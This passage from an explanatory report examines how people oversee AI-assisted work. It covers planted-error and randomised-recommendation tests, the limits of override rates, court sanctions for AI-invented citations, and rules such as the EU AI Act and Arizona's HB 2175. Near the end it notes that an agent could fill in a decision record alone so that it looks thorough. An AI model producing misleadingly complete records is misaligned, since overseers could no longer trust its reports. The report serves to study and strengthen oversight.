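A reviewer could catch every planted error and still follow the agent's recommendation whenever more than one option is defensible. To measure the recommendation's influence, the agency can flip a coin to decide which option the agent recommends, as Anthropic did in the farm trial. Suppose reviewers make 40 such choices. They pick the first option in 14 of the 20 cases where the agent recommends it, and in 8 of the 20 where it recommends the other. The agent's recommendation has shifted their choices by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points.

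With so few choices, the agency could detect only strong influence. It can use the same test to compare two ways of working, for example by giving half the reviewers one recommendation and the other half a case for each option. The agency should tell reviewers beforehand that it runs such tests, and afterwards which recommendations were random.

The agency can test the official's understanding by taking the report away and asking the official to write down, without the agent's help, which assumptions could reverse the conclusion and what would happen to the estimate if each were false. The outside evaluator compares the answers with a list made in advance. An official who names four of the five assumptions but forgets the one about the 400 leavers has failed, because that assumption alone turns a loss into a gain.

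When asked to justify their choices, most analysts in the farm trial repeated the agent's arguments, which is easier than stating the effect on the estimate.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers override an AI system, and may be tempted to treat a low rate as evidence that the system is reliable. But the same rate is compatible with very different situations:

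| Reviewer | Wrong answers per 100 | Overrides | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

An override rate alone doesn't show whether human review works. Suppose three reviewers each override 2 percent of the answers they review. Reviewer A has an excellent system and catches all its errors. Reviewers B and C have poor systems. B misses most of the errors, while C misses all of them and rejects two correct answers. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may be catching many errors or rejecting good work.

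A falling intervention rate also needs other evidence to interpret it. Anthropic found that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so people probably intervened less because they needed to less often. Without the success rate, the decline could equally mean that people had become inattentive.

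The labour agency can get that other evidence from its planted errors. If the official's override rate falls from 5 to 2 percent while the catch rate stays the same, the agent has probably improved. If both fall, the official is probably checking less carefully. But with only 20 planted errors in each test, the catch rate would have to drop from 60 to about 30 percent before the agency could be reasonably sure the drop wasn't due to chance.

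## Rules on who answers for AI-assisted work

The labour agency can measure how many errors its official catches, but somebody also has to answer for the ones that get through. Some laws and professional rules require only a signature from that person beforehand, while others require competence, independent judgement or an explanation.

### What a signature promises

American courts have often punished people for what an AI system supplied. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which doesn't mention AI, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind it.

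National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. He then submitted two more documents with false citations, including his response to the court's demand for an explanation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a trial. In October the lawyer had to pay $38,877.59 for the fees and costs of the attorney who had reported him. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI for research, but even on the lawyer's own account, he had broken Rule 11 by citing cases he hadn't read.

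Several reviewers don't necessarily catch errors in AI-assisted work. In an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a law firm partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer reviewed it but did not think a final review included checking cases. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

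Penalties have not stopped people from relying on AI-invented material in court. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had done so. It held 1,600 examples in June, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and 2,184 on 12 October, according to Vaquill AI (2026). The increase doesn't show that lawyers are becoming more careless, because the count would also rise if more people used AI or judges got better at noticing invented material. But some lawyers clearly haven't learned from the penalties. One in Louisiana, whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft, asked the chatbot to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

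Florida has made its rule on signing court documents more specific. Since May 2026, anyone who signs one represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026). Federal courts may not adopt a similar rule. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that papers prepared for an October meeting of the federal rules committee advised against adding a certification about AI, on the grounds that Rule 11 already gives judges the tools they need.

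Florida's wording names a specific task, so the signer can't easily claim to have misunderstood it, as the lead lawyer in Illinois did. But it covers only information. Anyone can look up a citation years later and prove that it was false. If the labour agency's official signed a similar promise about sources, the official could keep it and the report could still leave out the 400 trainees.

### Competence and the power to refuse

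Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely on AI output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
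- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These legal duties fall on the developer and the organisation, whereas American courts punish the person who signs. But Article 14 doesn't generally require the overseer to check any particular output. (For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.)

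Neither article applies yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national frameworks for assessing AI systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system for a listed use that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

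The same regulation relaxed a competence duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

If the labour agency were in the EU, an agent that chose which applicants got a place on the course would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes access to vocational training. An agent that evaluates the course probably wouldn't, since it makes no decision about any individual, even though its report could lead to the course closing for everyone.

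### Reaching a judgement of one's own

An overseer with the competence and power to override a recommendation may still approve it without forming their own view. Arizona has tried to prevent this in health insurance. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, an insurer cannot deny a claim as medically unnecessary, or directly deny advance approval for a treatment, until its medical director has individually reviewed the denial. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

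Arizona already required the medical director to sign a written denial explaining the reason, according to a summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025). A signature can be weak evidence of a doctor's review when software prepares decisions in bulk. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

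AI also prompted the campaign for the new law, as the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025) shows. The Arizona House passed an earlier version that would have banned the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds and made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without individual review. The final law contains neither provision and doesn't refer to AI. An advantage of its general wording is that a director can't defer entirely to a junior colleague or an outside consultant, as well as to AI.

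The word "solely" is the law's weak point. A director who reads an AI system's recommendation and glances at the patient's file has not relied solely on the recommendation, and the law sets no minimum time for a review. A regulator could get better evidence of how much directors rely on the recommendation by varying it at random, as in the farm trial.

The law also requires review only for denials, so an insurer can let software approve claims on its own. That makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, but it would be a bad model for the labour agency. If the official checked only reports that the course had failed, errors in the course's favour would go uncorrected more often, and the course would look better than it was.

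### Being able to explain

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, said that physicians remain responsible for the care they give when they use AI. Under its guidance, a physician who follows an AI system's recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and one who departs from it should document why. The guidance is advisory, and each state board decides its own cases. It could also encourage busy doctors to agree with the system to avoid some paperwork.

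A proposed US rule of evidence, Rule 707, would require an explanation of how the AI system works. Expert witnesses in federal courts already have to meet Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party might instead present an AI system's output through a witness who merely "pressed the button", as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put it. The committee drafted Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence.

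Its revised draft of May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. Under the accompanying note, courts should in most cases reject the evidence if nobody can explain the process. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Courts would also consider whether the validation cases resembled the one at hand, and whether anyone could reproduce or audit the output.

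This rule is not in force and may never be. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports objections that the original version could cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that the cost of experts would favour richer litigants. The committee decided in May not to advance the rule. At its October meeting, according to Baker Botts, invited experts struggled to define "AI-generated". Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI rules. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

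A person can give a good rationale for a decision without being able to explain the AI system, or the other way round. The labour agency's official could justify counting all 1,000 people who enrolled without knowing anything about language models, and an engineer could explain the model to a court without knowing that anyone had left the course. The rationale matters more for the agency, because the official can rerun the agent's code and change its assumptions. But the analysts in Anthropic's farm trial could also give rationales, and many of those came from the agent. A stricter rule would require the signer to explain why they rejected the best alternative.

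### How intelligence analysts separate evidence from judgement

Intelligence analysts seldom have complete information and may never learn whether they were right, so their readers can't wait for results before deciding whom to trust. US Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version dates from 2015, requires US analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives.

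Suppose an analyst has to say whether a country will restrict grain exports by spring. An AI system reviews satellite images and news reports and writes that the government is hoarding grain and will soon restrict exports. That sentence combines three kinds of claim. The images show that port stocks have fallen by 30 percent, which is information. The system has assumed that the government moved the grain into its own stores, although a poor harvest could also have reduced the stocks. The prediction that the government will soon restrict exports is a judgement.

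Once the analyst has separated these, they can work out how much the judgement depends on the assumption. Suppose they think there is a 70 percent chance that the government is hoarding. They put the chance of restrictions at 90 percent if it is and 30 percent if it isn't. The overall chance is then

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%.

The directive has a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. The analyst can therefore write that restrictions are likely, but would be unlikely if the hoarding assumption is wrong. The directive requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on and to explain what would follow if it proved false. A reader would then know that a report on the harvest could overturn the conclusion.

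The labour agency could adopt this standard almost unchanged. Its report would then have had to state that the $1,000 gain assumes the 400 leavers can be ignored, and that including them produces a loss of $600. The standard applies to the finished report regardless of who or what drafted it, which is useful when an AI system writes much of the text. This is also a limitation, because an AI system can easily write the paragraph of assumptions and alternatives too, and the analyst may accept it as uncritically as the rest.

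British guidance focuses more on how the work is done. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), tells people who introduce AI to ask where data came from, why somebody produced it and what might distort it. In its example, a police officer who deals with an incident by verbal warning may leave no record, so crime data partly reflects what officers chose to write down. Dstl also warns that a team can spend months cleaning data and remove some of its meaning.

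Dstl pays unusual attention to the risk of making analysts doubt themselves too much. It contrasts healthy scepticism with "overwhelming self-doubt", which resembles what happened to the physicians in the heart-sounds trial who gave up correct answers. It also expects AI to cut decision times from weeks to minutes, but expects people to lose some of the time saved working out why the system gave its answer. An organisation that allows only minutes for a decision will probably skip that work.

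The British guidance doesn't require anyone to sign off the result, and its remarks on what AI can't do are now old. It and the American directive work better together, because an analyst who has asked why the data exist is more likely to notice an assumption that belongs in the report.

### Who can be an author

Researchers who put their names on a paper accept responsibility for it as well as credit. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, expects every author to be accountable for the work. It has said since 2023 that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be accountable in this way.

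Mathematicians were divided in 2026 over whether only humans should be listed as authors. Thousands signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. But Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Supporters of listing a model as an author can reasonably argue that this gives credit more honestly than naming a person who did not find the proof. A machine-checked proof also needs no author to vouch for its steps. But somebody still has to answer for whether the formal statement says what the paper claims, and for whether the paper acknowledges earlier work. A company can do this because it can publish corrections and face consequences for its mistakes, but a model can't. A paper could describe the model's contribution fully and name the people who checked the statement, so that readers know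 whom to ask even if mathematicians never agree about the credit.

### Responsibility without control

Each of these rules assumes that the responsible person can do what it requires. Ben Green doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. The evidence that reviewers miss errors has grown since then. His more serious criticism is that these policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer complaints by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and so avoid asking whether it should use the system at all.

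That person then becomes a "moral crumple zone", the danger already familiar from medicine. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but operators thought it was closed because an indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

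Suppose the head of the labour agency bought the AI agent, set a deadline that left an hour for review and never asked whether anyone could check an evaluation in that time. If the report turns out to be wrong, people can easily blame the failure on the carelessness of the one official who signed it.

Defenders of named responsibility reply that it gives people a reason to demand better tools. An official who will have to answer for a report has good reason to insist on a list of assumptions, access to the code and enough time to use both. If no one person is responsible, nobody has much reason to provide these things. This reply is convincing where the person can refuse to sign. A senior lawyer can usually hold back a brief until somebody has read the cases. A junior official who would lose their job for delaying a report has the same reason to ask for better tools but no power to get them.

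Penalties therefore work better when they also apply to whoever controls the conditions of the work. The Illinois firm had once required lawyers to get approval from its leadership and its IT department before using AI in briefs. By the time of the false citations, it only told them to review the output "meticulously". This is a clear example of what Green describes, and the court was right to make the firm pay five times as much as the lawyer.

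Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before using it. The public could then review that case. The planted-error test could provide some of the evidence. If the official catches only two of six planted errors in assumptions, the agency head knows that the official's approval offers little protection against such errors. The head should then have to answer for relying on that approval.

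### A record of one decision

People can't divide responsibility fairly after a failure unless they know who decided what. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes how a judge ordered a lawyer to explain in detail how she had drafted two briefs containing invented cases. She described her "typical" process, which included checking every citation by hand, but never said where the invented ones came from. The judge noted that a manual check would have exposed them instantly, and fined her $2,500.

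The labour agency can avoid this by recording each important decision when somebody makes it. Suppose the decision is whether to publish the agent's claim that training raised earnings by $1,000 a year. With the illustrative figures from the earlier checks, the record might look like this:

| What the agent supplied | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay of $21,000 for people who finished and $20,000 for people who never enrolled | The official traced both figures to the survey files. State earnings records changed the gap by only $100 | The official accepted the figures |
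| Two earlier evaluations that found similar gains | The official read both. One gain applied only to men whose earlier pay was known | The official removed the claim |
| The assumption that the 400 leavers can be ignored | The official reran the analysis with everyone who enrolled and got a loss of $600 | The head of the agency rejected the assumption, because the report is about the effect of enrolling |
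| People who never enrolled as the comparison group | Pay records showed that they had earned $1,000 more than the trainees before the course | The official rejected this group |
| People who applied too late as a replacement group, on the assumption that they resemble the trainees | Their earlier pay was within $100 of the trainees' pay. Nobody could check their motivation | The official accepted the assumption and stated it in the report |
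| Pay in the first year as the outcome | The official also ran the analysis for the second year | The head of the agency had already seen the results, so the report gives both years |

The agency does not publish the $1,000 claim. It instead reports that enrolling raised annual pay by an estimated $200 to $400 in the first year and $800 to $1,000 in the second, depending on the statistical model. It adds that these figures are too high if the late applicants were less motivated than the trainees and would have earned less anyway.

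The record should also identify the version of the agent, its instructions and the data files, so that others can repeat the work. It should include how long the official had for the review and whether they asked for more time. If the late applicants turn out to have been less motivated, the record will show that the official knew of the risk and disclosed it. If the official asked for two days and got an hour, the head of the agency will have to explain why.

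The agent can fill in the first column, since it can list the files and settings it used, but the official should write the other two without its help. A record the agent completed alone would look just as thorough, so an outside evaluator should occasionally pick a row and ask the official to repeat the check.
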